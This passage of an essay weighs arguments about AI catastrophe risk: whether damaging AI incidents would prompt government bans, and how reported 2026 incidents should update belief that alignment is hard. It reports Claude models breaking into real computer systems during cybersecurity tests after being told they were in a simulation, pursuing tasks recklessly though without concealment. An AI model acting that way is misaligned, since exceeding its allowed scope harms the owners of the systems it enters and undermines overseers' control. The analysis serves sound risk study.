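An AI system that did a trillion dollars of damage would confirm the fourth premise, but it might make the fifth less likely by frightening governments into acting. Soares expected such warnings to achieve almost nothing, noting that Covid-19 had not led the world to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. He also thought an AI system able to do that much damage would probably be able to kill everyone, so there might be no warning. Carlsmith thought an AI system that killed 50 million people would provoke research bans and even threats of war against countries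 that built large computing clusters.

There should soon be some evidence on how readily governments will intervene. The median LEAP expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This doesn't count towards the forecast because the models had already been released, but the government intervened faster than someone with Soares's view of governments would have expected.

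AI systems that misbehave can provide evidence about the third premise. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

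How much this should change anyone's mind depends on what they expected beforehand. The table describes four imaginary people who start with Carlsmith's probabilities, including 40% for the third premise. They differ only in how likely they thought incidents like these would be if alignment is hard (the third premise) and how likely if it isn't.

| Expectation before the incidents | Probability if alignment is hard | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Third premise | Catastrophe by 2070 |
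|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models will be reckless in tests either way | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 44% | 5.7% |
| Recklessness is somewhat more likely if alignment is hard | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 50% | 6.4% |
| Models that understand rules will follow them, unless alignment is hard | 80% | 20% | 4 | 73% | 9.3% |
| If alignment is hard, models will hide what they do | 20% | 25% | 0.8 | 35% | 4.5% |

The third person, who shares some of Thorstad's confidence in language models' moral understanding, has the most reason to become worried. The first person already expected trouble, so their view hardly changes. The fourth becomes slightly less worried, because the models did not try to conceal what they had done.

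After the event, the first person can easily claim the third person's likelihood ratio, or a sceptic can claim that reckless behaviour was always likely. Only a forecast written down beforehand can rule this out. Multiplying by the ratio once for each of the four incidents would also overstate the evidence. The models came from one company and had been told the same false thing about their surroundings, so after the first incident the other three were much less surprising.
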